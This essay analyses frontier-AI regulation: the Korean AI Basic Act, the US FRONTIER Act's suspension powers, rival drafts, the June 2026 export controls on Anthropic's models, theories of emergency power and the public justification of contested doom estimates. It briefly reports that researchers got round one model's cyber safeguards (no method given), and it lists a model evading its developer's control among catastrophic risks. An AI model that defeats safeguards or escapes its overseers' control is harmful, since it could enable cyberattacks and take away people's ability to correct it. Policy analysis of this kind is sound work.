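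South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases duties on both a system's use and its training compute. It treats hiring as a "high-impact" use, so a business that supplies a recruitment tool must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain its results as far as is technically possible. Separate safety duties apply above a training-compute threshold set by government decree, currently 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

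The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the business to stop or correct it. A business that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Because the order depends on a violation, the ministry could not use this power if a developer had followed every rule and its model was still dangerous.

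### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, but it could also be narrow. For example, the secretary might bar the general public from using a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, while letting approved security firms use it.

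The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
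- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the harm is still some way off. For example, a model that could help someone disable a power grid next year might pose a present risk today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, since otherwise almost every catastrophic risk would count.

The procedure has four stages.

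1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days. The secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
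3. The secretary may then issue a final order, with a written finding that states the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions in it or the imminent risk passes.

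The time limits protect companies, but the hearing is not fully independent because the secretary, who issues the order, can also appoint the officer who first reviews it. The court cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order that no judge ever reviewed. The bill limits this harm by forbidding a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

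No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could sue over any attempt. But an official who restricted a model for another reason might avoid the rule. Whether the rule would have prevented the export controls of June 2026 depends on the government's stated reasons for them.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

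Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a rival proposal. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and the negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have. The three senators had a draft by October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Trump had suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

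That October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. As in the House bill, no other federal agency or official could order a suspension.

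Anthropic would be one of the few companies subject to this law, so it has an obvious interest in making suspension difficult. Export controls had also cut off access to two of its models for nearly three weeks in June. But the damage threshold matches the one in the House bill and is similar to the one in SB 53, so it is not a case of Anthropic arguing for special treatment.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
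|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | House bill | Under negotiation in September | Company proposal |
| Who stops the model | European Commission | Commerce secretary | Unsettled in September; possible role for courts | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of harm | No fixed figure | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Unsettled in September | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
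| Must the risk be imminent? | No | Yes, but "present" risks count | Unsettled in September | Yes |
| When a court is involved | Afterwards, if the provider sues | After a final order | Under discussion | Before any suspension |

The House bill and Anthropic's draft differ most in when a judge is involved. Requiring a judge's approval first would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. It would also take more time, though judges in other cases can issue temporary orders within a day. Under the House bill, the court reviews the final order for whether the secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so it might uphold a decision it would not have made itself. A judge who decides first would have no decision to defer to, and would need to understand the technical evidence well enough to rule on it.

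Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers. A model that helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon could fall under the House bill but would be outside the three categories in Anthropic's draft. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department, while the House bill's verifiers must earn a licence. CNA quoted Bullock calling Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. That comparison seems right, at least for how easily the government could act.

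Two other proposals fall on either side of these. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Any power to suspend a system depends on this, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. At the other extreme, Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A statute would have to specify which humans and which tasks, or nobody could tell when a project became illegal.

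### Federal law in place of state law

The House bill would replace much of what the states have done. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill aims to displace. States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

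This is narrower than the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena reports that for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the provision could displace the three state laws on frontier developers, among others. Bullock judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its effect on state law made it harmful overall.

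Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects. In June, the company opposed overriding state rules unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft may meet that condition, since Anthropic describes it as an expression of the framework, but Anthropic wrote both documents.

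The FRONTIER Act could produce two odd results. First, it would give large developers up to a year to publish their frameworks but does not delay its limits on state law. If those limits reach existing laws, as the bill's sponsors intend, California might have to stop enforcing its rules before the federal ones began. Second, the emergency shutdown power that Californian officials proposed in November might survive, because the bill does not list suspension among the subjects it takes from the states, and its ban on other suspension orders applies only to federal officials. A court could still find that the power conflicted with the federal scheme.

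### The gap before suspension

American regulation of frontier models is graduated mainly by which developers it covers. Large developers have duties that small ones don't, but even the strictest state duties consist mostly of publishing information, reporting and, later, submitting to audits.

| Instrument | In force | Enacted for later | Voluntary or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | SB 53; EU AI Act | RAISE Act, January 2027 | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft |
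| Audit or official testing | EU AI Act | SB 315, from 2028 | White House testing and Accord (voluntary); FRONTIER Act; Senate and Anthropic drafts |
| Duty to reduce risks | EU AI Act, for systemic-risk models; South Korea | EU high-risk uses, December 2027 and August 2028 | Senate draft |
| Testing as a condition of release | None for frontier models | None for frontier models | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
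| Suspension or withdrawal | EU AI Act; South Korea, for violations | None | FRONTIER Act; Senate and Anthropic drafts; California's proposal |
| Prohibition | Certain uses in the EU | None | Sanders and Casar's bill |

The FRONTIER Act would add the power to suspend, but it would only partly fill the gap in powers short of suspension. Suppose that on 1 March a verifier tells a very large developer and the Under Secretary that the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate, though no catastrophe is imminent. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do by 15 March. The verifier then has a week to say whether this is enough, and the developer must send the government a full response by 31 March. If the developer is late, it can face a penalty of $1 million a day, but the bill provides no equally clear penalty if it responds on time and declines to fix the weakness.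 The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but that might only confirm the first.

Officials would have some indirect ways to act. Large developers would have to comply with their own published frameworks, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make them do so. Much would depend on regulations, not yet written, in which the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. If the regulations required developers to promise to correct serious weaknesses before release, a court could enforce that promise.

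Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for a wider range of tools to make companies correct known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Because Fathom has good reason to praise the bill, its criticism carries more weight than its praise. The Senate's duty of care could provide such a tool if the final text let officials order improvements as well as ask for proof. The EU can already require a provider to reduce a systemic risk before resorting to withdrawal of the model.

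The small biological-design model is also far below the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, and the bill covers only models built for a wide range of tasks. The commerce secretary therefore could not use the emergency power against it, even after finding that it was likely to help someone start an epidemic.

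## Emergency powers and their abuse

The bills before Congress would let the government suspend a model, subject to hearings and time limits. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline without either. People usually defend such shortcuts by pointing to the size of the threat and arguing that delay could be fatal in an emergency. But a power that can stop a catastrophe can also do enormous harm in the wrong hands, which supports placing stronger limits on stronger powers.

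### Locke's prerogative

In chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke explains why governments need prerogative, the power to act without or against the law for the public good. Legislatures are not always sitting, are too large and slow for urgent business, and cannot foresee everything. Obeying the law to the letter can also do harm, for example when stopping a fire means pulling down an innocent neighbour's house.

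Locke's defense of prerogative gives officials a strong argument for emergency action against a dangerous new model. But he allows prerogative only for the people's good, and he says that they may limit it by law whenever they like. He also warns that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to liberty, because people let a ruler they trust act as he pleases, and a worse successor then claims the same freedom as a right. When the people and the executive disagree about whether an act was for the public good, Locke says that no one on earth can judge between them, which leaves resistance as the only check on prerogative.

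### The case for deferring to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defend wide executive power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assume that a competent government has already taken every measure that improves security without restricting liberty. Any further gain in security must then reduce liberty, and a greater threat justifies a greater reduction. They argue that the executive is better placed than judges to decide how much liberty to give up, because it has secret information, acts quickly and can change course. Judges know less, and their careful methods do more harm when delay may lead to deaths. Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts should defer to the executive more in emergencies.

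They claim only that judges would do no better than the executive, not that the executive usually decides correctly. They answer the objection that frightened officials overreact by arguing that fear can also draw attention to neglected dangers, and that judges get frightened too. They also doubt that emergency powers tend to become permanent, since governments have given up many of them after wars.

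Comparing the executive with the courts is sensible, but the result depends on the facts of each case. The executive may ignore its expert advice or have a grudge. Judges' ignorance is also partly the government's doing, because officials can withhold evidence and then cite the court's lack of information as a reason for deference. And judges can enforce some limits, such as an order's expiration date, without knowing anything about security.

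### Whose liberty and whose security

In "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the idea of balancing liberty against security. In practice, one group may lose liberty while another gains security, although the image of a balance suggests that each person trades some of one for some of the other. If the police detain members of a minority without trial, most citizens may feel safer without losing any liberty themselves. Asking whether "we" should accept the exchange hides the fact that the majority is giving up other people's liberty.

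Waldron also points out that a loss of liberty may not improve security, which is the concern behind the suitability step of the proportionality test. People sometimes support harsh measures because they want to see the government do something. Restrictions also enlarge the state's power, which officials can use to hurt the people they are supposed to protect. These objections don't rule out every exchange of liberty for security, but they do mean that a government should be able to say who loses liberty, who benefits and why it expects the measure to work.

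### Claiming an existential threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory, which explains how governments come to have exceptional powers, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone, usually a person in authority, makes a bid for power by declaring that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state, a culture or an economy. The speaker then claims a right to break the normal rules to deal with it. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves from ordinary politics into emergency politics, where people defer instead of bargaining and voting.

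Companies can make such claims as well as governments. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. It wanted to explain its own caution, but it had also given a justification to anyone who wanted to take the release decision away from it.

The theory offers no way to distinguish true alarms from false ones. A health minister who correctly warns of an epidemic makes the same kind of claim as one who invents an epidemic, and so do Bostrom and Huemer. But if people can gain power by raising an alarm, others have a good reason to ask them for evidence.

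### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defensive use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary.

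At 1 p.m. the next day, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), government officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models everywhere.

The order was formally narrower than a ban. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models remained available.

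Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters about chip exports to China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But his order covered foreigners from every country, and he did not say what military-intelligence use he feared.

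It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. According to the essay, the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, but under the department's regulations, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

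In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal authority plausible, partly because answers that helped an adversary build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

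The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence and reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included over 100 organisations, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

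In return, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials had therefore gained influence over later models through an order about one jailbreak.

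### The government's reasons and its critics

The Commerce Department published no reasons. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who posted it on X the day after the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards, that this amounted to a working cyberweapon, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

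Officials may have had reasons for the order other than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an access list of 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links with China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls before Fable came out. If foreign access was the main concern, the jailbreak only gave officials an opportunity to issue the order.

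Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. It tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and says that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic stands to gain from this account and chose whom to show the report to, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

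The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly. At least five other companies had called officials about the model, and nobody could be sure on 12 June that Amazon had found the worst flaw. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had paused access.

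That case is much stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Mythos 5 users were vetted, and they didn't need a jailbreak because their version already had fewer safeguards. Suspending only Fable would have dealt with Amazon's discovery and let defenders keep using Mythos. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) says the shutdown lasted 18 days and calls for a response between those two extremes.

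Waldron's questions are awkward for the government. American agencies gained time to prepare, while allied governments and businesses lost a way to defend themselves. The order may also have added very little security. If ordinary models could find the same flaws, an attacker could switch to one of them. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

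Londono's broader complaint, in an essay for the Cato Institute, is that no statute sets criteria for such a decision, no threshold has to be met, officials need not publish their reasons, and the company cannot appeal. A president could therefore pull a model he thought "too woke" by calling it dangerous. The claim about appeals goes slightly too far. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion, a legal software firm, sued on 23 June, alleging that the order had cut off its developers in Canada. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so such a suit is much harder to win than one against an ordinary regulator.

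Members of Congress also lacked basic information about the order. On 18 June, four of them, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which evaluations he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, whether he had skipped a notice process that the statute requires, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Under a licensing law, a company would normally know the answers before it released anything.

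Later events made the criticism more persuasive. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said he would use export controls and other powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). A company can refuse to cooperate even if its model is safe. Michael is vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 4 November, nearly five months after the order, he promised that the government would soon set out all the laws that apply to AI companies (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

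### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 is a different matter, although people often mention the two together. It came after contract talks failed over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the designation barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan say no American business had received this label before.

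The Pentagon cited national security for the designation, but its dispute with Anthropic concerned the terms on which the company would supply its models, not what criminals might do with them. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of the models. The designation is therefore no evidence that the models were dangerous, and it cannot support moving them into a stricter tier.

Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, so the claim that it was retaliation is not settled. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Kelley (2026) also reports that ruling in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But in September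 a divided appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in another case that national security concerns justified the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

The designation gives people reason to wonder about the motives for the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection, but Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, greeted the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Both men may have been sincere, but without a published standard, an honest official cannot show that a grudge played no part.

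### Safeguards, applied to the June order

A greater threat can justify letting officials do more while tightening the rules on how they decide. A mistaken demand for documents wastes a few weeks of a company's time, but a mistaken suspension takes a product away from millions of people, and a corrupt official can make much more use of the threat to suspend. Checks that would be excessive for a document demand may therefore be worthwhile for a suspension. Posner and Vermeule would object that such checks cause delay, so each safeguard has to be judged by how long it would have held up the order of 12 June as well as by what it would have changed.

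Congress could have written a statutory trigger that allowed suspension only if a model gave attackers substantially more help than the tools they already had. Lutnick would then have had to compare Fable with other models, and Anthropic's tests would have been directly relevant. Because legislators write the trigger in advance, it need delay the first order only while officials check the facts. Lawmakers cannot foresee everything, as Locke pointed out, but they can partly make up for this by describing the harm, such as mass casualties, without listing every way a model might cause it. A trigger achieves little alone, however, since the military-intelligence regulation already had one and Lutnick still applied it to every foreigner in the world.

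Officials should publish their reasons for using emergency powers, but not instructions for a jailbreak. They could say what kind of threat they feared, what the company had to do about it, and whether other models had the same flaw, which Just Security argued the department should explain. Sacks gave a short public account within a day, so secrecy cannot have prevented a summary, which might have taken a few hours to write. Independent experts could then have challenged the claim about a cyberweapon in the first week, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. Publishing reasons would be useful even if it changed nobody's mind, because officials could not easily substitute different ones later.

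The government could have asked a judge for a temporary order before acting. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and federal judges can hear urgent requests in that time, privately if the evidence is secret. Seeking approval first might have delayed the shutdown until late that evening or the next morning. The judge would probably have deferred on the technical facts, as Posner and Vermeule recommend, but she could have asked why Mythos had to be shut down too and whether remote use is an export at all. The government might have lost on the export question even if the danger was real. That risk is a reason for Congress to write a suitable power rather than for the government to avoid courts. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to replace this early review. Legion sued on the eleventh day, a week before the controls ended, and the California ruling on the supply-chain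 designation came about six months after the designation was made.

**An expiry date** would not have delayed the order. Whether it would have changed anything depends on its length. The House bill's 45-day limit for a provisional order would have run until 27 July, almost four weeks after Lutnick had lifted the controls. A 14-day limit would have forced him to justify a renewal by 26 June, the day he partly relented anyway. An expiry date would also strengthen a company's bargaining position. A company facing an order with no end may promise almost anything to be rid of it, but if it knows the order will lapse, it can refuse demands that have nothing to do with the danger. The drawback is that an order might lapse while the danger remains.

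**Rising supermajorities.** In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder for the legislature to renew each time. He was thinking of terrorist attacks and drew on South Africa's constitution, which requires a 60% vote for repeated extensions. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority could then extend the powers for about two months, after which the required share would rise to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. The table applies the two-week version to the June order, counting votes in a full House of Representatives (the Senate would also have to agree).

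| Period | Approval needed | Votes out of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 26 June | President alone | None |
| To 26 August | Majority | 218 |
| To 26 October | 60% | 261 |
| To 26 December | 70% | 305 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 348 |

The administration would have issued the first order just as quickly, but by 26 June it would have needed a public vote, and the twelve questions would have come from people whose support it needed. It might well have settled sooner to avoid the vote. If the controls had lasted into 2027, any 88 members could have ended them.

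Ackerman's scheme suits temporary dangers. He wanted to stop a frightened majority from turning a temporary emergency into a permanent one, so he gave a minority growing power to block extensions. But a model that can break into banks will still be able to do so in six months, and a fifth of the House could then end the emergency restrictions on it for reasons of party or local employment. Permanent dangers need an ordinary licensing law, which a simple majority can pass and later amend. Ackerman's rule would give Congress time to write such a law and the president a strong reason to ask for it.

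### When the emergency is too fast

The obvious objection is that checks designed for slow decisions may fail in an emergency. Suppose a laboratory is about to publish a biological-design model that would help someone start an epidemic. Once people have downloaded the model, no court can recover the copies. If a judge needs six hours to reach a decision and the laboratory will publish in two, a requirement for prior approval would keep the state from stopping the release.

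Most of the safeguards survive this objection, because they apply after the first order. The exception is a judge's prior approval, which is worth waiting for only if it saves more than the delay is expected to cost. Suppose that one proposed order in five is a mistake, that each mistake would cost the public $2 billion, and that a judge would catch them all. Prior approval then saves an average of $0.4 billion per order. If waiting adds a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, its average cost is $0.1 billion, and officials should wait. If it adds a 1% chance, the average cost is $1 billion, and they should act at once and see the judge afterwards. The law can allow for both cases by letting officials skip prior approval when they certify that there is no time, with any order issued that way expiring within days unless a court confirms it.

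Officials will be tempted to certify that there is no time even when there is. A court can discourage this by examining the certificate later, and the June case shows why it should. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that the government had not objected. Some of the urgency on 12 June was therefore avoidable.

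Acting first and checking later also assumes that the state can undo what it has done. Anthropic could switch its models back on, although Legion argued that a company cannot recover the ground it loses during a suspension. If officials ordered a company to destroy a model's weights, a later ruling in the company's favour would not bring the model back. In such a case, officials should suspend the model and not order its destruction until a court has heard both sides.

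## Whether contested risk estimates can justify coercion

An official who respects every limit on emergency powers still has to judge how dangerous a model is. If the danger is a flaw in banking software, experts can test it and will often agree, but they do not agree even roughly about the worst outcomes. People who work on AI call their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe "p(doom)". According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts' estimates range from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who each run an AI company, have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%.

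Some of the people who estimate the probability of "doom" may be answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the term generally includes extinction but can also cover the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Even a shared definition would hardly reconcile estimates of 0% and 100%. A government that restricts AI development because of the risk of extinction is coercing people based on an estimate that many informed people reject.

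### Reasons that all reasonable people can accept

Public justification is the principle that coercion must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it between two simpler standards, consent and truth. A law can pass the test without everyone's agreement, but it does not pass merely because its supporters are right. One common defence is that forcing people to obey for reasons they could not reasonably accept is disrespectful, because it treats them like objects and ignores their ability to think. A government that closed every café on a holy day because the majority's religion required it would fail the test, even if that religion were true.

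The word "reasonable" stops the principle from giving everyone a veto, so a man who wants to commit murder cannot block the law against it. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live by fair terms that others can also accept. They also recognise that honest, intelligent people will go on disagreeing, partly because evidence is complex and experience affects how people weigh it. Rawls therefore wanted political argument to leave out disputed religious and philosophical doctrines, and to use the conclusions of science only when they are not controversial. The rule about science is the important one for AI because nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and the dispute is mostly about whether it is likely.

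Taken strictly, that rule would stop a government from restricting a new pesticide while competent toxicologists disagreed about it. Rawls avoided some of these results by applying public justification only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so an ordinary licensing law for AI might not need public justification. Philosophers who apply the principle to all coercion often make it easy to satisfy instead. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) explain in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that, on such views, a law can be justified to someone who thinks it far from ideal if they consider it better than no law.

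Some philosophers think a law can be justified to people who accept it for different reasons. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who worries only about stolen credit cards could both accept compulsory security tests. Only the first has a reason to accept a ban on training more capable models.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against restrictions on AI development. Their first premise is that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a 10% risk of extinction must therefore be able to explain that figure to the people who lose by the restriction, such as companies that rely on downloadable models. The official owes them an explanation because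 they can't ignore the restriction as they could a racing tip.

Their next premise is that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for forecasts of extinction.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no reference class is perfect, so the difference from car insurance is one of degree, but they think the difference is enormous.

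Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use these to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and no comparable theory connects small AI accidents with large ones.

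The remaining way to estimate the risk is to rely on people's judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. Some were AI experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions such as elections and wars. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

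| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The difference between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates is large enough to change whether a policy is justified. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a ban would cost the public $10 trillion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $1,000 trillion of damage. The ban is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2%, which is lower than the experts' median but higher than the superforecasters'.

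Few participants changed their minds. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports two findings that support Narayanan and Kapoor. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that a general outlook explains some of the differences. The two groups also disagreed least about nuclear war, where there is some history to draw on, and most about AI.

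### What a forecaster's record can prove

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record on other questions tells us whom to trust. Someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting an event that resembles nothing in the past. They also argue that forecasters can exaggerate rare dangers with little effect on their scores. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score.

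That figure depends on giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck swamps the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the better forecaster gains about 0.0025 points on each of these questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. (This assumes, like the original example, that the true probabilities are evenly spread.) The lead becomes 95% reliable after roughly

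(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,100

questions about rare events. Collecting them would be difficult but not hopeless. The doubt about whether skill carries over is more serious, because a thousand questions about floods and coups might say very little about superintelligent AI.

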